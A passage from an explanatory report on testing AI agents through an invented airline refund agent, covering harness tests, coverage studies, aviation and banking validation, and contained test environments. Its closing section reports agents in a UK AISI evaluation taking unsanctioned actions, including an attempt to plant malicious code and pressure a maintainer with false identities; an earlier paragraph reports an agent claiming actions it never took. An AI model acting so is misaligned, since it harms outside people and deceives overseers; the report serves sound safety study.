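| Permission check | A $500 refund goes through; a $501 refund waits for an employee |
| Parser, which reads the model's output | A refund request without a booking reference produces an error and no payment |
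| Memory | Notes about one customer never enter the text for another |
| Retry logic | After a timeout, the harness checks the payment record before it pays again |

The memory test is especially valuable because its result holds however the model behaves. If the harness never gives the model a stored note, the model can't reveal it.

This invented unit test covers requirement R1, the $500 limit on unapproved refunds per booking:

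```python
def test_two_refunds_cannot_exceed_the_limit():
    payments = FakePayments()
    tool = RefundTool(payments, limit=500)

    first = tool.refund(booking="AB12", amount=300)
    second = tool.refund(booking="AB12", amount=300)

    assert first.status == "paid"
    assert second.status == "needs_approval"
    assert payments.total("AB12") == 300
```

`FakePayments` stands in for the payment company, so no money moves. Each `assert` line stops the test with an error if its condition is false. The last one matters most, because a tool could report "needs_approval" and pay anyway.

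### Replacing the model with a script

Integration tests are harder to run with a live model because it costs money, its output varies, and it may not produce the rare behaviour the engineers want to test. Kohl and colleagues replace it with a mock that has the same interface but returns outputs the tester chose in advance. The test can then compare the trace, a record of every tool call, with what should have happened.

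In this invented example, the payment system pays the first refund but holds back its reply, and the scripted model asks for the refund again:

```python
def test_late_reply_does_not_pay_twice():
    payments = FakePayments(hold_first_reply=True)
    model = ScriptedModel([
        call("refund", booking="AB12", amount=120),
        call("refund", booking="AB12", amount=120),
        say("I have refunded $120."),
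    ])
    agent = Harness(model, RefundTool(payments, limit=500))

    agent.handle("Please refund the fare difference.")

    assert payments.total("AB12") == 120
```

The $500 limit would not catch this fault, since two $120 payments total only $240. The test passes only if the harness detects the repeated request. It does not measure how often the real model would request the same payment twice.

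Testers can invent the script or take it from a recorded failure. A recording has to include the model's output as well as the customer's message, because the model may respond differently next time. A script need not cover the whole conversation. For a BMW agent that helps drivers, Kohl and colleagues scripted the opening, in which the agent scans the car, and then let the live model handle a request for winter tyres. The test checked the trace for the right appointment.

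A fake is useful only while it behaves like the part it replaces. Contract tests check this by testing whether a program keeps to its contract, which is the agreement between two programs about what each sends and expects. The airline's engineers could run the same contract tests on `FakePayments` and on the payment company's own test service. If the real service starts returning "pending" where the fake returns "paid", a test fails, and the engineers have to update the fake before they can trust the integration tests again. Kohl and colleagues also warn against replacing every part with a mock, because the test then gives no real insight into how the parts work together.

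### Bugs where the model and the harness meet

Some faults appear only when the model produces a particular output and the harness handles it badly. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found 255 such faults in the public bug reports of four projects. Two are coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini-CLI, and two are toolkits for building agents, LangChain and CrewAI.

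In one case, the model wrote a description of a code change and used backticks in it, as programmers often do around function names. The harness passed the description to the command line, which treats text between backticks as a command to run, and the text between the backticks vanished from the description. The model's output was valid. A unit test using a string with backticks would have found the fault without a model.

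The same kind of model output can cause different failures in different harnesses. Unexpected tool arguments, such as a missing value, caused 62 of the bugs. LangChain crashed in 11 of its 12 cases. Gemini-CLI often returned the error to the model to retry, and 13 of its 29 cases became loops of failed attempts. In a refund tool, such a loop could cost more than a crash.

The most common symptom, in 108 of the 255 reports, was a silent error, where the agent carried on normally and produced a wrong result. One Codex user got a message that the agent had opened the browser's developer tools and inspected a network request, but the agent had no permission to use those tools and the log contained no such calls. The true share of silent errors may be higher, because Chen and colleagues could study only errors that somebody noticed and others discussed. To test requirement R3, which forbids false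 confirmations, the airline could use a scripted model that confirms a change it never requested, and check whether the harness stops the message.

### Coverage and mutation score

A set of tests can pass because the software works or because the tests check very little. Engineers use three common measures to tell these apart. Suppose that the invented refund tool contains this code:

```python
if total <= limit or approved:
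    pay()
```

Line coverage is the share of executable lines that run during the tests. One test with a $120 refund runs both lines, so it gives 100% line coverage of this fragment. Branch coverage is the share of possible decision outcomes that occur during the tests. The $120 test gives 50%, because the condition is never false. A second test, with an unapproved $600 refund, brings branch coverage to 100%.

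Both measures count code that ran, even if the test didn't check the result. Mutation score measures whether tests detect faults. A program makes many copies of the code, called mutants, each with one small deliberate error, and runs the tests on every mutant. The tests kill a mutant if at least one of them passes on the original code and fails on the mutant.

mutation score = mutants killed / mutants generated

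One mutant of the refund code replaces `<=` with `<`. The $120 and $600 tests still pass, so the mutant survives despite full branch coverage. A test at exactly $500 kills it. If a programmer made the same mistake, the agent would send every customer owed exactly $500 to a supervisor.

### Ten widely used agent systems

*Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) applied these measures to ten open-source agent systems. Each had at least 10,000 stars on GitHub, a recent release, and automated tests that the researchers could run.

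They paid special attention to code that depends on the model's output. For an agent program A, they defined it as

LDH(A) = {h ∈ H(A) | there is an s ∈ S with s → h}

where H(A) is the set of statements in the harness, S is the set of statements that call a model, and s → h means that h depends on s, directly or through other statements. LDH stands for "LLM-dependent harness". Their analysis program starts at each model call and follows the output through variables, function calls and decisions until it finds no further dependent statements. In the invented agent, the parser and the $500 check belong to this set because they handle an amount that the model chose. The code that loads the airline's settings does not.

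On average, this code made up 22% of the lines in the ten systems and 32% of the branches, so it contained more than its share of decisions. The existing tests covered it as follows:

| System | Lines covered | Branches covered | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code | 93% | 83% | 71% |
| Roo Code | 68% | 62% | 61% |
| OpenClaw | 57% | 51% | 53% |
| OpenHands | 55% | 53% | 42% |
| Aider | 54% | 49% | 35% |
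| SWE-agent | 45% | 44% | 24% |
| Browser Use | 28% | 25% | 25% |
| PR-Agent | 27% | 26% | 17% |
| GPT Researcher | 11% | 11% | 4% |
| RD-Agent | 5% | 7% | 4% |
| Average | 44% | 41% | 34% |

The tests therefore missed about two thirds of the deliberate errors. Some 38% of all the deliberate errors were in code that no test ran, and another 26% were in code that the tests ran without detecting the change. In eight of the ten systems, the tests covered a smaller share of the model-dependent lines than of the project's lines overall.

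Coverage varies widely between projects, and the two lowest, the research tools GPT Researcher and RD-Agent, pull the average down. Without them, average line coverage would be 53%. The figures count only the automated tests stored with each project. Developers may also run their agents on benchmarks, which would exercise some of the code counted as uncovered here, but developers can rarely tell from a benchmark score which line was wrong.

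Xiong and colleagues randomly sampled 700 decisions from the model-dependent code to see what kinds the tests missed. The tests exercised every outcome for 26% of them and no outcome for 50%. They exercised every outcome for more of the decisions about tool calls (38%), probably because a tool's list of arguments shows a tester what to vary. They did so for only 9 of the 51 decisions about recovering from errors. The invented airline's code for handling a late payment reply would be in this group.

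Every system used mocks extensively, so mocks alone don't explain Kimi Code's high score. Its developers built shared helpers that produce fake model responses with all the required fields, replay realistic sequences of calls, and imitate the services around the agent. OpenClaw also had many fakes, but its developers organised them less systematically, so each new test took more work to set up. This difference could plausibly explain the gap in their scores, but the comparison covers only two projects, and OpenClaw has about five times as much code.

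The researchers then built HarnessTester, a program that finds model-dependent code that tests do not cover and has a language model write tests for it. HarnessTester gives the language model rules for realistic test set-ups and lets it look up the relevant definitions in the project. After two hours per project, line coverage of the model-dependent code had risen by an average of 26 percentage points.

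HarnessTester's ability to find real bugs is more informative. It exposed 43 of 250 past bugs that the existing tests had missed, compared with 2 for the best general-purpose test generators. Without its support for realistic set-ups, it exposed 15. The full version missed the other 207 even though the researchers had told it which function or class to test.

They also ran it on recent versions of the systems, choosing 100 functions from each codebase, and checked every failing test by hand. They found 122 bugs, 88 of them new. Developers had confirmed 69 of the new ones by the time the paper was submitted. Another 11 were in Roo Code, whose public repository no longer accepted reports. The model fees came to about $82, not counting the researchers' time.

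One of the new bugs was in Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser. When it saves a history of its actions, it is supposed to replace passwords and other secrets with a label. The code did this for plain text and simple lists, but skipped any list inside another list. The generated test put a made-up secret, "token-123", in an inner list, saved the history and found the secret still readable in the file. This bug can appear without running a language model, and training the model further would not fix it.

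### Several routes to the same action

Code coverage measures only which code the tests ran, so it can't show that a control is missing. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) looked for controls in the code, settings, documents and tests of 157 open-source agent projects.

Most projects had some visible protection. In 152 of them, the agent could do similar things by several routes, such as changing a file with its file tool, through the command line or through a plugin. Of these projects, 93% had some form of approval or authorisation, 70% had a sandbox (a closed-off area where an action can do little damage), and 66% had rules about permitted actions. Specific protections were less consistent. Credentials such as passwords could leak through the configuration of 155 projects, and 36% of those had no visible way to manage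 or mask them.

A control on one route to an action does not necessarily protect the other routes. Dai and colleagues identified 123 projects in which an action that needed a check in interactive use may also be reachable in another mode, such as an automatic one. In one project, a request to the programming interface could run commands on the host computer without a login, and they found no sandbox. They treat these paths as candidates for review and did not confirm that each was a vulnerability.

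The invented airline would have the same problem if its $500 check were in the chat software. A program that refunds hundreds of passengers after a storm might call the payment system directly and skip the check. Dai and colleagues recommend attaching each control to the action it protects instead of the route used to reach that action. The airline would put the check immediately before the payment and run the same tests through the chat, the storm program and the supervisors' screen.

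Their counts of tests show a similar pattern:

| Kind of test | Projects | Share of 157 |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional tests | 137 | 87.3% |
| Security or safety tests, such as blocking a forbidden website | 95 | 60.5% |
| Evaluations of behaviour, including multi-step tasks and simulated attacks | 78 | 49.7% |
| Tests with hostile instructions hidden in the agent's input, or similar attacks | 8 | 5.1% |

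Dai and colleagues conclude that tests for crossed boundaries, attacks and multi-step failures are rare. Their numbers support this strongly for attacks but less strongly for boundaries, since three in five projects had at least one security or safety test. But that count includes projects with only one such test, and testing that one website is blocked gives little evidence about whether other routes are blocked.

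The study also does not measure whether these controls work. It counts a sandbox setting even if the setting is faulty, and it misses controls on a company's private servers because they are not in the public code. The researchers used a language model to help summarise the material and checked the candidates by hand, but did not measure how often two reviewers agreed. Xiong and colleagues did examine how well tests worked. All ten of their systems had conventional tests, but those tests missed most of the deliberate errors.

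### How aviation checks its tests

Aviation authorities in the United States, Europe and Canada approve aircraft software mainly under the DO-178C standard. It assigns each piece of software a level based on the worst effect a failure could have, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety).

The standard requires tracing, which means recording links in both directions between requirements, code, tests and results. An inspector can start from a requirement and find the lines that implement it and the tests that check it, or start from a line of code and find out why it exists.

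Engineers write the tests from the requirements and only then measure how much of the code those tests ran. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), which uses the previous version of the standard, explains why they work in this order. If the tests did not reach some of the code, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may do something nobody asked for. Coverage analysis therefore helps find unintended functions, which requirements-based tests can easily miss.

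DO-178C keeps three tiers of coverage, which depend on the software level, as confirmed by LDRA, a company that sells testing tools. Levels A to C need statement coverage, which is close to line coverage. Levels A and B also need decision coverage, in which every decision has been both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), in which tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

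The invented refund code, `total <= limit or approved`, shows the difference:

| Test | Total within limit | Employee approved | Pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120 | True | False | Yes |
| $600 | False | False | No |
| $600, approved | False | True | Yes |

The first two tests are enough for decision coverage. They would still pass if a programmer had forgotten `or approved`, a mistake that would block every approved refund above $500. The third test exposes that mistake and completes MC/DC.

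For a decision with n inputs, MC/DC generally needs at least n + 1 tests, while testing every combination needs 2ⁿ. The difference is small for two inputs, but some decisions in airliner software from 1995 had 36 or more conditions. Testing every combination of 36 separate inputs would take about 22 years at 100 tests a second.

### What carries over to agents

The requirements-first approach suits the harness well. The airline can link R1 to the code that adds up refunds, and that code to the tests above. It can require MC/DC for the few decisions that protect money and private data, and accept less thorough coverage for the code that formats a greeting. Applying all of level A to the whole harness would cost far more than the risk of a wrong refund justifies.

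Aviation practice also shows a limitation of HarnessTester, which starts from uncovered code. Hayhurst and colleagues explain that tests written from code don't meet the standard's coverage objective. Such tests can't reveal an unimplemented requirement, and their writers tend to accept whatever the code does as correct. Generated tests can find bugs with little effort, as the 122 examples show, but the airline still needs someone to derive tests from R1.

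Mutation testing can show whether the tests cover the most important controls. Dai and colleagues propose that every powerful action should have a test that fails when someone removes its protection. The airline could delete the $500 check in a copy of the code and run the tests. If they all still pass, they would not detect the loss of that check in a later update.

None of this tests the model. The code that runs a language model mostly repeats the same arithmetic on a very large set of numbers, called weights, produced by training. One customer message may run nearly all of that code, giving almost full coverage, and the next may get a disastrous answer from the same lines. The answer depends on the weights and the text the model receives, which coverage tools don't measure. Theprose in the harness also goes untested. Tests with a scripted model would all miss the earlier change to the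 refund tool's description, because the script's replies don't depend on it.

Tracing fails for a similar reason. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), a comparison of aviation certification with AI governance, notes that nobody can trace a requirement to particular weights. It quotes an aviation report on neural networks that calls the link between requirements and implementation "statistical rather than deterministic". The airline can trace R1 to a few lines of code, but it can't identify the part of the model that implements the rule that a customer who reports a death must reach an employee.

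Small, closed problems are an exception. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a neural network that replaces a set of lookup tables. Engineers can divide its inputs into a finite grid, compare the network with the tables at every point, and store each deviation. Europe's aviation regulator demands that the trained model be tested against its requirements. Checking every point meets that demand, which testing an ordinary sample could not. Customers' messages cannot be divided into a finite grid in this way. Aviation's standards bodies have also drafted ED-324, a separate process standard for products that contain AI. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) lists it as open for consultation in 2025.

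## Validating the model on its own

Model validators test the model without the harness by giving it inputs with known answers and counting its mistakes. Their methods work well for a model that makes one kind of prediction, but a language model inside an agent makes many kinds, and its output at one step becomes part of its input at the next.

### A model with one job

Suppose that the invented airline, before it had an agent, used a small statistical model to sort refund requests. For each request, the model estimated the probability that the airline owed a refund, and an employee made the decision. The numbers in this example are invented.

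Validation starts with deciding what the model will be used for, because the airline can't choose test data or an acceptable error rate until it knows that. The airline can tolerate more mistakes from a model that determines which requests employees read first than from one that determines who gets paid.

The developers train the model on a random four-fifths of last year's requests and hold out the rest. Testing on held-out data, also called out-of-sample testing, can reveal that a model has memorised details of its training cases that don't help with new ones. This model is right on 96% of the held-out requests. But those requests come from the same year as the training data and fall under the same fare rules, so validators also run an out-of-time test, which uses data from a later period. The airline changed some fare rules in January, and the model is right on only 92% of the 10,000 requests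 from February, which is the better guide to how it will perform in March.

Accuracy hides the kind of mistake. If the airline treats a probability of 80% or more as a "yes", the February results look like this:

| | Refund owed | No refund owed |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answer is yes | 1,600 | 400 |
| Model's answer is no | 400 | 7,600 |

Precision is the share of "yes" answers that were right, here 1,600 of 2,000, or 80%. Recall is the share of the refunds owed that the model found, which is also 80%. Which matters more depends on the use. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, gives the examples of a hiring tool, which may need high recall so that it doesn't miss deserving candidates, and a content moderation tool, for which precision may matter more. The airline's model is useful for sorting a queue. But if software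 paid out on every "yes", it would make 400 unauthorised refunds in a month, and the airline tolerates one.

Calibration means that the model's probabilities match what happens. Validators group the predictions and compare each group with the results:

| Average predicted probability | Requests | Refunds owed | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7,500 | 150 | 2% |
| 50% | 500 | 250 | 50% |
| 90% | 2,000 | 1,600 | 80% |

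A common summary, the expected calibration error, weights the gap in each group by the group's size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |predicted_b − actual_b| = 0.75 × 0 + 0.05 × 0 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02

The error of two percentage points matters more than its size suggests, because all of it comes from the requests that the airline would most like to pay automatically. Calibration isn't enough by itself either. A model that gave every request a probability of 20% would be perfectly calibrated here, but it wouldn't help anyone tell the requests apart.

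Validators also compare the model with simpler alternatives. Answering "no" to every request would be right 80% of the time, because the airline owed a refund on only a fifth of them. Suppose a two-line rule, which answers "yes" if the airline cancelled the flight or the ticket is refundable, is right 91% of the time. The model is then one percentage point more accurate than a rule that anybody can check.

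Once the model is in use, the airline compares the model's predictions with what happened, including the results of customers' appeals. Employees who see a prediction before they decide may just agree with it, and then the prediction has influenced the outcome it is checked against. Having employees decide a sample of requests without seeing the prediction would reduce this problem.

### What a held-out score assumes

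A test score estimates the model's average error on future cases:

R(f) = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼P [ℓ(f(x), y)] ≈ (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the model, x is an input and y is the right answer. The loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and P is the distribution the cases come from. The estimate is good if future cases come from the same P and the model's answers do not change P. Both conditions roughly hold for the refund sorter while the fare rules stay the same. Its prediction about one request does not affect what the next customer writes.

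An agent breaks the second condition within a single request. If a_t is the model's action and r_t the result that the harness returns, the next input is roughly

x_{t+1} = (x_t, a_t, r_t)

The distribution of inputs therefore depends on the model, and two models that start with the same customer soon face different inputs.

Suppose the airline tests its agent's model on recorded conversations, checking what it would do next at each point. In the recordings, experienced employees checked the payment record after every timeout, so the test set has almost no conversations in which a payment was made twice. If the agent pays twice, its next input is unlike almost anything in the test set. That input also contains the agent's own earlier message with the wrong total, which the model may treat as correct.

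Benthall and Clark's calculation about accumulating errors assumed that each error was independent. Dependence can make things much worse. Take a model that makes a mistake on 1% of familiar inputs, in a run of ten steps. With independent errors, the expected number of wrong steps is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. Now assume that the first mistake leads to unfamiliar inputs on which every later step is also wrong. The probability that step t is wrong is then 1 − 0.99ᵗ, and the expected number of wrong steps is

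Σ (1 − 0.99ᵗ) for t = 1 to 10 ≈ 0.53

That is about five times as many for the same held-out score. Real agents also notice and correct mistakes, which can lower the number again, but a test on recorded inputs measures neither effect.

Model validators have seen similar feedback before. A bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it, so its own decisions shape the data for its next model. But a bank usually has months to study the effect and adjust, while an agent's mistake can affect its next decision within seconds. GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, argues that agentic systems weaken three other assumptions behind banks' controls: that periodic review is enough, that the model's form is stable, and that its uses have clear boundaries.

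### How US banks validate models

Banks have the most developed institutions for model validation. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance that bankers know by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017. On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

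The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into numerical estimates. Simple arithmetic and fixed rules don't count. This definition is narrower than the one from 2011, and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell lists it among the main changes. If the invented airline were a bank, its refund sorter could be a model under this definition, but its $500 check, a fixed rule, would not be.

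SR 26-2 covers conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring, which are three of the four usual parts of model validation. For conceptual soundness, reviewers examine the method, the choice of data and the developers' tests. Outcomes analysis may include back-testing, which applies the model to past periods whose results the bank already knows. In ongoing monitoring, the bank looks for changes in products, customers or markets that make the model less reliable. When results drift too far from expectations, the bank may adjust or rebuild the model, or correct its output by hand.

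The agencies also describe "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective experts throughout the model's life. These experts need enough expertise to find problems, enough independence to report them, and enough standing in the organisation to get changes made. At the airline, this could be a fare specialist whose bonus does not depend on the launch date and who can postpone the launch rather than only advise against it.

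Banks put more work into validating models that matter more. The agencies judge a model's importance by its purpose and its exposure, meaning how much of the business depends on its output. Banks generally validate a model before first using it. If a bank urgently needs a model sooner, the agencies suggest limiting its use or watching it more closely until it is validated.

The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

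### Generative and agentic AI fall outside

The agencies say in a footnote that they left out generative and agentic AI because such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". The footnote leaves banks responsible for choosing suitable controls for any system outside the guidance. A bank that runs a customer-service agent therefore has to decide how to validate it, and may have to explain that decision. *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, June 2026) relays a Reuters report that regulators had begun asking banks about AI during routine examinations.

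In April the agencies also promised a request for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". The request would invite comments from banks and others. It had not appeared by mid-June, according to DefenseStorm (2026), which sells security services to banks. The consultancy CRA still called it "planned" on July 9 in *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). There is no clear sign that it has appeared since.

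Meanwhile, the OCC issued its own framework for examiners on November 4, 2026. *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026), titled after the US government's current term for AI, applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. Under the framework, risk depends more on the consequences of failure, the authority people give the system, and the degree of human oversight than on technical sophistication. For example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents (OCC, 2026).

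The framework's guidance on validation is cautious. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that some principles of model risk management "may be instructive", but that banks may need to adapt them for systems that change quickly, vary from run to run, or depend on models that a vendor keeps updating. Monitoring may have to cover rare events that cause serious harm as well as average performance. According to the summary, the framework sets no new expectations for banks. It gives examiners a list of topics to raise, but banks still have no agreed procedure for validating an agent.

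### When the model comes from a vendor

The invented airline buys its language model from a supplier that trained it for thousands of purposes. The classical steps then carry over unevenly:

| Element | Does it carry over to the agent's model? |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Yes, but the airline has to write it, because the supplier built the model for general use |
| Held-out and later-period data | Yes, if the airline makes its own test cases |
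| Error measures | Only for narrow tasks with a right answer |
| Calibration | Partly; a written answer comes without a dependable probability |
| Comparison with other models | Yes, though the best model on one task may be poor on another |
| Conceptual soundness | Weakly; outsiders see little of the design or the training data |
| Outcomes analysis | Yes for payments and bookings, less well for conversations |
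| Ongoing monitoring | Yes, and it has to cover the supplier's updates |
| Effective challenge | Yes, almost unchanged |

Held-out testing requires knowing what data the model was trained on. The airline can't know this if the supplier keeps the training data secret, and that data may include well-known public tests and their answers. The airline can instead write new questions about fare rules it issued after the supplier finished training. It can also use private conversations with customers, provided the supplier has never had them.

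SR 26-2 partly addresses this problem in its section on models bought from vendors. The agencies accept that a vendor may keep its code, data or methods secret, but they describe understanding the model's design, development data and performance as good practice. They allow outside parties to do the validation. They also let reviewers assess conceptual soundness by comparing the model with others instead of examining its theory. An airline could compare competing language models in the same way. The comparison can show which model reads fare rules best, but it gives little reason to expect that model to behave well on an unusual request. The rules for vendors may also change, since the agencies have proposed new guidance on third-party risks. In November 2026 they gave the public more time to comment (Federal Reserve, *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management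 guidance*, 2026).

The lack of a single target variable is a harder problem. The refund sorter had one thing to predict, and the airline eventually learned the right answer. The agent's model has to interpret a message, choose a tool, fill in an amount, decide whether to hand the conversation to a person, and write something kind to someone whose father has died. The airline can test some of these tasks separately, such as whether the model reads the fare rule correctly, or whether it hands over old conversations that staff marked as needing a person. These tests take little effort and are worth running. But the airline can't add up their error rates to get the rate of wrong refunds, because a mistake in one task can cause, hide or cancel a mistake in another.

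Effective challenge carries over best because it concerns people and authority more than statistics. The airline's fare specialist can't retrain the supplier's model, but she can insist on a different version, take away a tool, lower the refund limit or refuse to approve the launch. Any of these would meet the condition that a challenger can get something changed.

### One score, different refunds

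Singapore AISI describes how the same weakness in a model can cause different errors depending on where the model is used. A general-purpose model that makes things up may invent a historical fact. In a customer-service chatbot, it may invent a refund policy. An agent may also pay the wrong refund or tell the customer about a payment it never made. Singapore AISI concludes that a high rank on a public leaderboard doesn't guarantee that a model, or a system built on it, is fit to deploy.

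A second invented example shows how this can happen. The airline compares models A and B on 1,000 questions about fare rules, and each answers 950 correctly. It then tests each model in two harnesses on 1,000 simulated requests in which a refund is due. In the "open" harness, the model writes the refund amount itself. In the "form" harness, ordinary code calculates the amount, but the model has to fill in six fields, including a reason code.

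In the open harness, model B enters the whole fare instead of the difference in 10% of the cases where it has read the rule correctly, while model A gets the amount wrong in 2% of such cases. The form harness prevents this error, but with it A leaves a field blank in 8% of such cases and B in 4%. The refund never goes out when a field is blank.

| | Fare-rule questions | Correct refunds, open harness | Correct refunds, form harness |
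|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 931 of 1,000 | 874 of 1,000 |
| Model B | 95% | 855 of 1,000 | 912 of 1,000 |

Each figure is the 950 correctly read rules multiplied by the success rate of the tool call, so A's figure in the open harness is 950 × 0.98 = 931. The models score the same on the question-answering test, but A does better in one harness and B in the other. B's wrong amounts cost the airline money, while A's blank fields leave customers without money they are owed.

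The gap was larger in a real comparison. CORE-Bench is a benchmark that tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of published scientific papers from their code and data. In *CORE-Bench is solved* (December 2025), Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University reported results for the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, in two harnesses. The model scored 42% with CORE-Agent, the harness he and his colleagues had used for the benchmark, and 78% with Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for programmers. Correcting errors in the grading then raised the second score to 95%.

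Anthropic's guide to evaluations reports the same case as a rise from 42% to 95%, which combines the effects of the new harness and the better grading. The harness accounts for the first 36 percentage points, or 16 of the benchmark's 45 tasks, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the comparison covers only one model and one kind of work, and it can't identify which feature of the harness helped because the two harnesses differ in many ways. A model may also do unusually well in a harness from its own developer.

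In practice, the invented airline would use a model test to rule models out. A model that misreads a fifth of the fare rules is not worth a full trial. If a model reads 95% of them correctly, the airline should go on to run a full trial in the harness it intends to use.

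## Building a realistic and contained test environment

The invented airline has tested its harness and its model separately, but it has not yet observed them handling a whole request together. That requires a test environment where bookings change, money moves and customers reply. The airline can learn more from a more realistic environment, but the agent can also do more damage there during the test.

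### Five places to run the agent

| Environment | What it reveals | What it misses | Harm the test can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mocked tools, with replies written in advance | How the agent handles a chosen reply, including a rare one | The effects of its actions on later steps | Almost none |
| Simulated service with a database that testers can reset | Whole runs and the records they leave | Whatever the builders did not think of | Little, unless a wrong setting connects it to a real system |
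| Copy of production | Odd old records, outdated fare codes, misspelled names | How customers respond; changes since the copy | Leaked private data; messages to real customers |
| Shadow operation, on real requests but without effects | The real mix of requests, including storms | What customers would have replied to the agent | Leaked private data; extra load on live systems |
| Limited live trial | Real customers' reactions and real consequences | Rare failures, because the trial is small | Wrong refunds and lost journeys, up to the trial's limits |

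Mocks are awkward for testing whole agent runs because they don't keep track of changes. A mocked reservation tool may confirm that a booking has moved to Saturday, then return Friday when the agent looks it up. The agent then has to deal with a contradiction that exists only in the test. A simulated service stores the change, so the next lookup returns Saturday.

In shadow operation, an employee deals with the customer while the agent receives the same messages. The harness records the changes and refunds that the agent requests but does not carry them out. This works well until the agent and the employee do different things. If the employee offers a Saturday flight when the agent would have asked about budget, the customer's next message answers the employee, and the rest of the conversation no longer tests the agent's choices. The agent can also affect the live system just by reading from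 it. If the reservation system holds a seat for ten minutes whenever someone looks it up, a shadow agent could make flights look full.

For a live trial, the airline might send 500 of its 10,000 monthly requests to the agent and have an employee approve every refund. At the tolerated rate of one unauthorised refund in 10,000 requests, the expected number in the trial is 0.05, so finding none is only weak evidence that the agent meets the limit. A trial is better at exposing kinds of failure that nobody had thought to simulate. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, the company saw new failures that its pre-deployment tests had not captured. It paused access, built new tests from those failures, added monitoring of whole trajectories, and then restored limited access.

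### The airline's simulator

The invented airline does most of its testing in a simulated service. It keeps the harness, instructions and tool descriptions the same as in production, and replaces only the systems behind the tools. The simulated reservation system has 2,000 bookings, and other buyers can take seats while the agent is working. The simulated payment system can make a payment, refuse it, or make it and hold back the reply. Before each run, a program restores the bookings, the payments, the date and the agent's saved notes. If it didn't restore the notes, a note from one run could change the next.

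The testers plant some records, called seeded records, to create the situations that the hazard analysis found:

| Seeded record | Simulated customer | Failure the run can expose |
|---|---|---|
| A booking with a $300 refund paid this morning | Insists that the money never came | A second $300 without approval, which breaks R1 |
| A Saturday flight with one seat, which someone else buys during the run | Agrees to the change | A confirmation of a change that never happened, which breaks R3 |
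| A booking for two, one of whom has died | Writes "he won't be needing his ticket now" | No handover to an employee, which R2 was written to ensure but may miss |
| A stranger's booking | Has the reference and surname from a photograph | Access for someone with no right to the booking (H4) |

A second language model plays the customers. It works from a card that lists what the customer wants, what she knows, what she wrongly believes, and what she mentions only if asked. One card describes a woman who thinks her ticket is refundable when it isn't, and who will pay up to $50 more for a morning flight. The testers have to check this model too, because it may reveal facts too early or accept whatever the agent proposes. They can compare its conversations with past conversations with real customers. If real customers change their minds in one conversation out of eight and the simulated ones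 never do, the test is too easy.

An employee also tries each task with the agent's tools before the agent does, to make sure an acceptable solution exists. After the agent's run, the trajectory and final records go to whoever judges whether it was acceptable.

The test machines have no network route to the airline's real systems. The passwords in the harness work only in the simulator, and emails sent to the customers' addresses are not delivered. The only outside connection is to the language model's supplier. Before every session, a program tries to reach the real payment system and cancels the session if it succeeds.

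### Why containment is part of validation

Unlike a conventional test program, which does what a tester wrote, an AI agent chooses its own actions during a test. Every test therefore carries some of the risks of deployment, sometimes with safeguards switched off. Containment helps protect the public from those risks. It also helps keep the results valid, because an agent that gets help from outside the test environment hasn't shown that it can do the task inside it.

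The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a serious incident of this kind in July 2026. It was running seven models on simulated computer networks, where each had to solve a security challenge such as finding a protected piece of data. To measure the models' full capabilities, AISI had given them internet access and disabled the developers' filters against misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* states that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of these were among the 43 runs with the company's own model, Claude Mythos 5. The tenth was one of 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

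In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but it called the margin narrow in several cases because people's vigilance had stopped the agent, and no technical barrier would have stopped it if they had failed to.

AISI had left the internet open on purpose, so none of the agents had escaped from a sandbox. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the challenge appear to have no solution within the rules. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, but some agents broke them even with the correct instructions. The behaviour began on July 25, and general security monitoring detected it on July 28. AISI had no dedicated monitor for watching the evaluation as it ran.

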